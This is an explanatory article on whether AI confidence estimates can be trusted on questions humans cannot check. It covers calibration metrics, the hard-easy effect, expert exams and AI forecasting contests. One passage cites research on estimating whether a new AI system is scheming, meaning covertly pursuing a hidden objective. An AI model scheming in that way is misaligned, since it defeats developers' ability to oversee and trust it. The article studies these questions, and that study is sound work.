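# Can AI uncertainty estimates be trusted on questions humans cannot verify?

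## What is calibration, and why does checking it require known answers?

AI systems, especially large language models, can attach a probability to an answer, such as an 80% chance that a proof is valid or a 30% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June. Researchers normally test these probabilities by collecting questions whose correct answers they know independently of the system (the ground truth), having the system answer them, and comparing its confidence with how often it was right.

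Some of the questions people most want advice on are unverifiable, meaning that humans cannot check the answer at the time they must decide whether to rely on it. Examples are a forecast for 2060 and a proof too long for any mathematician to follow. To judge whether an AI system's confidence could deserve trust on such questions, it helps to know exactly what the ordinary calibration test measures.

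### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Of the answers to which a calibrated model gives 80% confidence, 80% are right; of those at 60%, 60% are right. In symbols, for every confidence level $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

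That model lacks discrimination, the ability of its confidence scores to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their average level. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

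The common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_m$ in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better:

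$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Suppose three imaginary models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Inflated | 95% on the 60 right answers, 85% on the 40 wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Graded | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

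The flat model is calibrated but doesn't discriminate, while the inflated model discriminates but isn't calibrated. A user could catch all of the inflated model's errors by rejecting any answer with a stated confidence below 90%, but would need questions with known answers to find that cut-off. The Brier score takes both properties into account. It equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination (which statisticians call resolution), plus a term that depends only on the overall share of right answers. The flat model's score is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and the graded model's is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15.

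Real models show the same split between calibration and resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several kinds of confidence on the same 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models that got only 28% of them right. The models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, about half that of a measure based on agreement among repeated answers (0.068). But the agreement measure had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). After adjustment for calibration, the stated confidence stayed close to the models' average accuracy, like the forecasts of someone who predicts the historical rate of rain every day.

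When a model's confidence scores only weakly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, a user who wants to act only on reliable answers has to discard many correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published values of AUROC, a measure of this separation, mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that is wrong a quarter of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5%, a user would have to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the user would still have to discard about 28%.

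### What a score can guarantee

ECE has a loophole. A model that reports its overall accuracy on every question scores close to zero, as the flat model does, so a developer who trains or selects for low ECE may get confidence that carries no information. The Brier score closes the loophole because it is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term for scores where higher is better. If $S(P,Q)$ is the score that a forecaster expects from reporting $P$ when its actual belief is $Q$, the rule is proper when

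$$S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper when only $P = Q$ reaches the maximum. The Brier score, as a penalty, works the other way up. A forecaster who believes $q$ and reports $r$ expects a penalty of

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = q(1-q) + (r-q)^2,$$

which is smallest at $r = q$. With a belief of 70%, an honest report costs 0.21 on average, a report of 90% costs 0.25 and a report of 100% costs 0.30.

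The guarantee covers only the honesty of the report, not the accuracy of the belief behind it. A forecaster with a badly wrong belief still expects its best score from reporting that belief. The guarantee also assumes that the forecaster cares only about its expected score and that the report changes nothing else, which fails when a forecast influences the event or brings its maker some other benefit. Finally, someone has to be able to compute the score. The Brier score and ECE both require the outcomes $y_i$, and AUROC requires knowing which answers are right and which are wrong. Gneiting and Raftery describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, whereas sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts, can be measured from the forecasts alone.

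Even with an answer key, small calibration errors are hard to detect. To tell whether answers given 99% confidence are right 99% of the time rather than 97%, an evaluator must distinguish one expected mistake per hundred answers from three. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) estimates that an evaluator using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, cannot detect calibration errors below about 0.028 for a typical model, whereas the limit for accuracy is about 0.006. The rarer a model's mistakes, the more questions an evaluator needs to check its calibration.

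A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on some kinds of input. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make typed decisions, one model had an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese inputs overall but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Part of that difference, though probably not most of it, is a statistical artefact, because ECE tends to be higher in small groups. Similarly, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibration at each step of a task does not imply calibration for the whole task. If a model is 90% confident in each of two steps and is right 90% of the time on each, both steps will be right in 90% of runs when their errors always coincide and in 80% when they never do.

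For many current models, the public has no calibration test results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the release documents of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results for dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers estimate a language model's certainty in four main ways, which can give different figures for the same answer.

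*Token probabilities* come with the machinery. A model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one, so the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Because the product shrinks as answers get longer, researchers often take its $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. But the result applies to only one wording, and a model that gives a fact high probability may split that probability among several ways of phrasing it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also note that the later training stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant tend to worsen calibration, even when they raise accuracy.

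*Stated confidence* is how sure a model says it is when a user asks. Users can ask for it on any question without access to the model's internals, so it is the figure most people see. It can depend heavily on how the user asks. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing when wrong answers lost points. The three measures barely correlated (between −0.07 and 0.25). The number was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but in about 27% of those cases the same model chose to pass.

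*Agreement among repeated samples* estimates confidence without asking the model to describe it. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the answers mean the same thing. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, use twenty samples and take the share that matches the model's default answer. They found this to be the most reliable of the methods that need no extra training. However, a model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it in all twenty samples, so the wrong answer will receive a high confidence score.

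Researchers train small classifiers, called *probes*, to predict a property such as whether an answer is correct from a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. Training a probe to predict correctness requires answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Ni and colleagues reduced the number of marked answers needed but still used 1,000. They first trained a model to predict how much its own answers agree with one another, then used the marked answers to correct it. The result came within about 2% of what more than 560,000 marked answers achieved.

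No single source of confidence estimates is best in every case. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models and found that stated confidence did best for one, while probes were generally best for the other two. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that whether stated confidence or token probabilities rank higher can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. All these rankings come from questions with known answers, so using them to choose which estimate to believe on an unverifiable question is an extrapolation.

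### Why an answer may be unavailable

The most familiar obstacle is time. Forecasts for next month can be checked next month, so a forecaster can build up a record. But the outcome of a forecast about 2060 will come too late for anyone who has to decide now.

For other questions, people could establish the answer, but only through expensive work such as years of fieldwork, a large clinical trial, or a team of specialists for each question. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 questions that users of the Stack Exchange websites had asked and nobody had answered. They built automated checkers to screen AI answers, and tested the checkers on a different set of hard questions whose answers they knew. Cost is the mildest obstacle in one respect, because an evaluator can sometimes pay for the answers to a random sample and use them to run an ordinary calibration test for the whole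 set.

Paying does not help when no human can judge the answer. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which people cannot practically verify a model's answers. They note that a person may still be able to confirm a specific alleged error, such as a counterexample to a step in a long proof. That can show that an answer is wrong, but finding no error does not show that it is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, faced a version of this problem in chess, where the best programs evaluate positions better than the people who might check them.

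Finally, some moral questions and some questions with vague terms may have no fact that makes one answer correct. If so, it is unclear what 80% confidence in an answer would mean.

Several of these obstacles can apply to the same question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers the probability that a new AI system is not scheming, where scheming means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Developers want to know this probability before they release the system. They cannot safely give the system a chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they must infer the probability from indirect tests. The paper argues that human judgement of such inferences is systematically flawed.

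### Two models that no test separates

Imagine two models, each of which gives 80% confidence to 1,000 checkable answers and to 1,000 uncheckable ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers that are right | 800 | 800 |
| Brier score on checkable answers | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Uncheckable answers that are right | 800 | 500 |
| Brier score on uncheckable answers | 0.16 | 0.34 |

An evaluator can see only the top half of the table, where the models are identical. They would get the same score on ECE or any other metric, however many checkable questions were added. More checkable data makes the estimate for checkable questions more precise but does not improve the estimate for the rest. Model B need not be deceptive. Its confidence might depend on how familiar a question looks, which predicts correctness on exam questions but not elsewhere.

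Wang generalizes the argument with one model and two possible worlds that differ only in which of the model's answers are true. The questions, answers, confidence figures and every signal computed from the model are the same in both worlds, so any calibration estimate made without ground truth must also be the same, and it is wrong in at least one of them. Having a second model grade the answers does not solve this problem if the grader sees only the same questions and answers. This worst-case result shows that such an estimate can be wrong, but not how likely that is.

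Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the matching result for accuracy in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with complete knowledge of one set of questions and answers, an evaluator who has only the questions from a new set cannot determine a model's accuracy on it without assuming something about how its questions and answers are related. One sufficient assumption is that this relation is the same in both sets and that the new set contains no kind of question missing from the old one. The evaluator can then reweight the old results to match the new mix of questions. Another is that only the frequency of each answer has changed, but this gives a different estimate from the same data, and the data cannot show which assumption holds. The first assumption is hard to take for granted with unverifiable questions, because they differ from checkable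 ones at least in whatever makes them uncheckable.

Such estimates can be quite good in practice. A simple method from Garg and colleagues predicted accuracy on many new datasets two to four times more precisely than earlier methods. They could report this because they had the correct answers for those datasets.

Trusting Model A over Model B therefore requires a further reason to think that calibration carries over to questions people cannot check. One reason would be a record of calibration holding up across comparable jumps, such as to harder questions or longer forecasts. Another would be evidence that the model produces its confidence by the same process on questions people can check and those they cannot. Consistency checks can also expose some bad confidence without known answers. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. It also matters whether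 the model's training or situation gives it an incentive to misreport its confidence.

A calibrated reference model can also reveal miscalibration without anyone looking up outcomes. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts 10% for half of a set of cases and 70% for the other half, while a calibrated reference model predicts 50% for every case. The first model's predictions average 40%, so the two models cannot both be calibrated, and the first model's predictions need correcting. The method cut ECE by more than 40% on common benchmarks for models of about eight billion parameters. It assumes that the reference model is calibrated on the cases in question, and that assumption needs separate justification when those cases cannot be verified.

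## Does calibration hold up as questions get harder?

A model's confidence on questions humans cannot verify would be easier to trust if its calibration had held up when questions changed in other ways. Difficulty is the simplest change to test. Evaluators can give a model easy and hard questions whose answers they know. Confidence usually falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does, so a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions can be badly overconfident on hard ones.

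### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists described this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect: people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation is statistical, and Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, apply it to AI. Difficulty acts directly on accuracy, but it affects confidence only as far as the person or model notices it. Suppose a model's confidence matches its accuracy when both are 80%, and moves by $b$ points for every point that accuracy moves. Then

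$$\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy} = (1-b)(80 - \text{accuracy}).$$

With $b = 0.5$, the gap grows steadily as accuracy falls:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | −7.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 60% | 70% | +10 |
| 40% | 60% | +20 |
| 10% | 45% | +35 |

A model can be overconfident on hard questions even when it is well calibrated overall. Suppose it has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of 50 others. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, the best it can do is give 70% confidence to every answer. It is then perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but 20 points overconfident on the hard half and 20 points underconfident on the easy half. So a good calibration score on a mixed set of questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on the hardest ones, let alone on questions harder than any in the set.

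Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets, after registering their analysis plan. The models' average stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT law school test, where they got 58.6% right. They were also overconfident when judging whether a given answer was genuine or deliberately false. Every model except the smallest was underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

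Comparing logic problems with trivia is a weak test of how difficulty affects calibration, because the two differ in other ways too. The logic result is also based on only 86 of the original 230 problems, since the researchers kept only those to which every model gave a usable answer.

### Changing the difficulty and nothing else

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to isolate the effect of difficulty. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower margin makes the question harder without changing the kind of task.

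US life tables supply the true probability. Let $q_i$ be the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i$ the chance that the person in the question lives to age $i$. A guess of $k$ years with a margin of $r$ is right with probability

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i.$$

With the 20-year margin, the models' average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. With the one-year margin, confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. The true probability fell by 82 percentage points and confidence fell by 46, so $b$ was about 0.56.

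The prompt for the hardest items makes their difficulty clear by stating the one-year margin, which covers only three possible ages of death. Confidence was still more than three times too high. The difficulty of a hard proof or a forecast for 2060 is less clear from its wording, so there is less reason to expect confidence to fall far enough.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than ordinary chat models:

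| LifeEval average | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Growth of overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

In the last row, 0 means that overconfidence doesn't grow as questions get harder, and 1 means roughly that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The reasoning models' guesses were about as good as the other group's, so their advantage was almost entirely in estimating how good those guesses were. However, Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the life tables may have been in the models' training data. A reasoning model that can reproduce the tables can calculate its confidence, which it can't do for most questions people can't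 check.

### Expert-level exams

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions by specialists in dozens of subjects, has been used to measure models' calibration since early 2025. Its calibration error resembles ECE but takes the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. When the exam came out, every model had an error above 80% and accuracy below 10%. By August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard got 25% right with an error of 50%. In November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page got 55% right with an error of 39%.

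Most of this apparently steady progress in self-knowledge may be progress in accuracy. If an overconfident model gives every answer the same confidence, its calibration error equals that confidence minus its accuracy. Adding a model's accuracy to its calibration error therefore gives the constant confidence that would produce the same error.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
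|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 8% | 83 | 91% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 20% | 34 | 54% |
| Leader, August 2025 | 25% | 50 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 97% |
| Second place, November 2026 | 47% | 20 | 67% |
| Leader, November 2026 | 55% | 39 | 94% |

The November 2026 leader has less than half of o1's calibration error, but a model with the same accuracy could match that result by giving 94% confidence to every answer. The leader's low error could therefore come from accuracy rising to meet high confidence, which nobody can assume will happen on questions where accuracy is unknown. The second-place model is more encouraging because it could not have such a low error without much lower average confidence.

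But lower confidence does not always mean that an answer is more likely to be wrong. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced o3's confidence scores with random numbers between 0 and 100, and the calibration error rose only from 34 to 36. They also saw no strong relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy. On GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems, o3 got 97% right but its confidence averaged only 84%. The average rose to 90% when they asked it to explain its confidence as well as its answer.

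How much a model's confidence falls as its accuracy drops can also differ between tasks. From GSM8k to HLE, o3's accuracy fell by 76 points and its average confidence by 29, so $b$ was about 0.4. On LifeEval, its $b$ was about 0.8. An evaluator who measured $b$ on one task and used it to correct o3's confidence on the other would have been far off.

HLE probably makes models look somewhat worse calibrated than they are. Some of its answer keys are wrong, so a model can be marked down for a confident, correct answer. *HLE-Verified* (2026) found that correcting faulty items cut Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error from 56 to 49 on the whole exam, and from 74 to 45 on the items that had needed revision. The exam also includes only questions that several leading models had failed, which favours confident mistakes. But the corrected error of 49 on the whole exam is still very large.

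### Newer models and longer reasoning

Results from 2026 give some reason for optimism about newer reasoning models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. A quarter of the questions were about things that only someone in the right place could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The others covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation and word-for-word recall of books. Random guessing with 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103, and GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting.

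However, five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of the newest. It scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation of models.

A human volunteer, with web access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right. With the same confidence on every answer, it would have scored 0.143 at best, and varying its confidence improved on that by 0.040. The volunteer got 70.5% right, for which the best score with uniform confidence is 0.208, and improved on that by 0.103. The volunteer got fewer questions right but was better at telling which answers to doubt, at least on this small test.

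The better models gave confidence near 25% on the unknowable questions and were, if anything, underconfident. Models seem able to recognise that they can't answer a question when the reason is obvious, but they are worse at judging less extreme difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, found that they could pick out the very hardest tasks, but that their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their own success.

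Calibration varies by developer, even among the newest systems. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under normal conditions and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

Many unverifiable questions also need long chains of inference, which lower the chance of being right even when each step is reliable. Twenty independent steps that are each 98% reliable will all be correct only 67% of the time. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested models on such chains using puzzles about made-up categories, so that models couldn't rely on memorized facts. The models received facts one at a time, and some facts overturned earlier conclusions. As the number of links between a new fact and the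 conclusion grew, the probability models gave to the correct answer fell in five of nine model configurations, rose slightly for GPT-5.1, and showed no significant trend in the other three. A fall can be appropriate when longer chains cause more errors, but the study didn't measure whether confidence fell by the right amount.

Its results on revising conclusions are more worrying. In puzzles about general rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 gave up a conclusion in only 3.5% of cases where new evidence defeated it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled such evidence as weakening its conclusion 95% of the time, but changed its answer only 20% of the time. A model that behaves like this could carry an early mistake through a long argument without becoming less confident. Sadhu and colleagues tested only one model, Qwen3-32B, both with and without extended thinking. Its accuracy was lower on contrary evidence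 than on supporting evidence, but extended thinking cut the gap from 67 points to one.

Models are also overconfident in an answer because it is their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answer either as the model's own reply or as a message from the user, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for the model's own reply, depending on how they measured it. The increase applied to wrong answers as well as right ones, so it should do most harm on hard questions, where more answers are wrong. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining, but instruction tuning remained the larger source of error, and the models tested were fairly small.

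### Beyond the answer key

Open problems in mathematics offer a harder test, because nobody knows the answers when the model states its confidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then spent up to three weeks on them. The researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87.

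| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of the problems, with proofs checked by the software Lean. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% for every problem. But its AUROC was 0.714, meaning it tended to state higher chances for the problems it solved, so its confidence was still of some use for choosing which problems to attempt.

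The model chose the study's problems itself, and anyone who picks the most promising items from a large pool tends to pick ones they have overestimated. It might have been less overconfident on problems someone else had chosen. The evidence that it ranked the problems well is weak, because five of the nine solutions came from two arguments, each of which settled several linked problems.

Still, the result shows how badly a correction based on easier questions can fail. For an average confidence of 61.7%, the straight line through LifeEval's easiest and hardest items would predict a success rate of about 59%, but the actual rate was about a sixth of that. The models and tasks were different from LifeEval's, but anyone who applies a correction from checkable questions to uncheckable ones faces the same problem.

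Training models to predict their own accuracy doesn't clearly solve the problem. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to do this on factual multiple-choice questions. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains it tracked how strongly they favoured one option. Like agreement among repeated samples, it could therefore be high when a model made the same mistake consistently. This is direct evidence that a confidence figure can look the same but come from a different process on questions unlike those used to calibrate it.

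### Hard for whom?

The hard-easy effect concerns questions that are hard for the model, which may not be hard for people. Questions that are hard for either may still have answers that people can verify.

| Question | For people | For an AI system | Can people check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many mugs in this photo have no steam? | Easy | Sometimes fails | Immediately |
| What colour was that kiosk in Madrid? | Easy for a passer-by | A guess | Yes, with a dated photo |
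| Is this open conjecture true? | Hard | Usually hard | Once someone finds a checkable proof |
| Who is winning this complex chess position? | Hard | Easy for a chess program | Often not |
| How likely is this 25-year-old to live past 70? | Easy with a life table | Easy with a life table | The outcome is decades away |

The mugs come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 prompts that people find simple. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single attempt, but their average success rate was 85.8% when they had to succeed repeatedly on every one of four related prompts.

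Calibration also depends on how familiar the subject is. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on factual questions in multiple languages. When most models gave more than 90% confidence on culturally unfamiliar questions, they were right only 20–50% of the time, though a local could presumably answer many of those questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model overall, had an ECE of 0.39.

Human judgements of difficulty are still useful in some fields. *SciPredict* (2026) asks models to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. The models' ratings of their own confidence and of each task's difficulty were poor guides to their accuracy. Human experts' ratings were better guides, and the models did better on tasks that the experts considered more feasible. Difficulty ratings from other models might also help, unless those models tend to make the same mistakes.

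A model may therefore be well calibrated or even underconfident on a question that humans cannot verify. For example, the outcome of a life-expectancy forecast can be decades away, but a good probability is available today. Subtracting 25 points from every confidence figure to offset the hard-easy effect would roughly correct LifeEval's hardest items, where the models gave 34% and the true probability was 10%. On the easiest items, it would lower 80% to 55%, when the true probability was 92%. To know which correction to make, a user has to estimate how hard the question is for the model, and the model's own confidence is not a reliable basis for that estimate.

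## How far do forecasting records support trust in longer-range forecasts?

Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when a forecaster gives a probability, but the answers to short-range questions are known soon afterward. Forecasting is therefore the closest available substitute for a calibration test on unverifiable questions. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. Even humans have hardly any track record on forecasts decades ahead.

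### How a live test works

In a live test, forecasters give probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes, and the organisers score the forecasts as the outcomes become known. The forecasting website Metaculus runs one of the main series of these tests, FutureEval. Its contestants are bots, which typically combine a language model with software that searches for news. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

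A team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It chose ten bots for the opposing team by their results on the other questions, because choosing them by their results on the shared 99 would have favoured bots that had been lucky on those questions.

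If the bot team gave probability $b$ to what actually happened and the Pros gave it $p$, the bots' score on that question is

$$100 \times \ln(b/p).$$

Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

### How answers leak into backtests

A live test takes months, so many researchers run backtests instead. They ask a model about events that have already happened but should be missing from its training data. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways the answers leak.

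The choice of test questions can also leak their answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 gives a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the researcher already knows the answer, it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way. When researchers write questions afterwards from news reports, the details can suggest that the answer is yes, because newspapers mostly cover things that happened. An example is whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. On one set of news-based questions, even weak classifiers could get more than 80% right by exploiting such shortcuts.

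Search engines are another source of leaks. A page can change without its listed date changing, and search engines rank old pages using newer data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages dated before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became famous only with the pandemic.

A model's training data may include information from after its official cutoff. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When a prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. This may have been a good guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the events used for testing, or using only events after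 the model's release.

Most of these leaks make a model look better than it is. They are one reason to discount the first claims of human-level forecasting, made in several 2024 papers. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* called those claims misleading, though FutureSearch sells AI forecasts and acknowledged this commercial interest.

Live tests avoid the leaks, but they can still reward overconfidence. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions can depend on one event, such as an election. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election with even odds. A forecaster that gives 50% to every outcome is certain of a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another picks a winner and gives 90% to every outcome that would follow. It scores 0.01 if it picked correctly and 0.81 if it didn't. Its average of 0.41 is much worse, but it has an even chance of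 beating the first forecaster. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty in forecasters who want the best expected score, but not necessarily in the many contestants who would rather finish first.

### Where AI forecasters stand

The gap between bots and Pros on FutureEval nearly vanished between 2025 and 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The last column of this table converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the Pros put at 70%.

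| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | Equivalent bot probability |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), which doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to +2.4, so either side could have had a modest advantage. Four of the ten individual Pros also beat every bot in the summer.

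The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot called laertes was in first place on 20 August 2026. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and no AI had won it before. Luck matters a lot in the Cup, which has only about fifty questions. An AI from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring, but partway through the summer its bot Preseen-Chestnut was 40th.

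A third comparison is with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets.

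However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on other questions. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that a fair comparison would give both sides the same questions at the same time with the same information. Hatch works for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the comparison using a statistical extrapolation, which it says becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. FutureEval doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence that AI has caught up on short-range questions.

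### Are the probabilities calibrated?

These contests mainly measure relative accuracy. A bot team that ties the Pros could share their calibration errors, or could be worse calibrated and make up for it with better discrimination.

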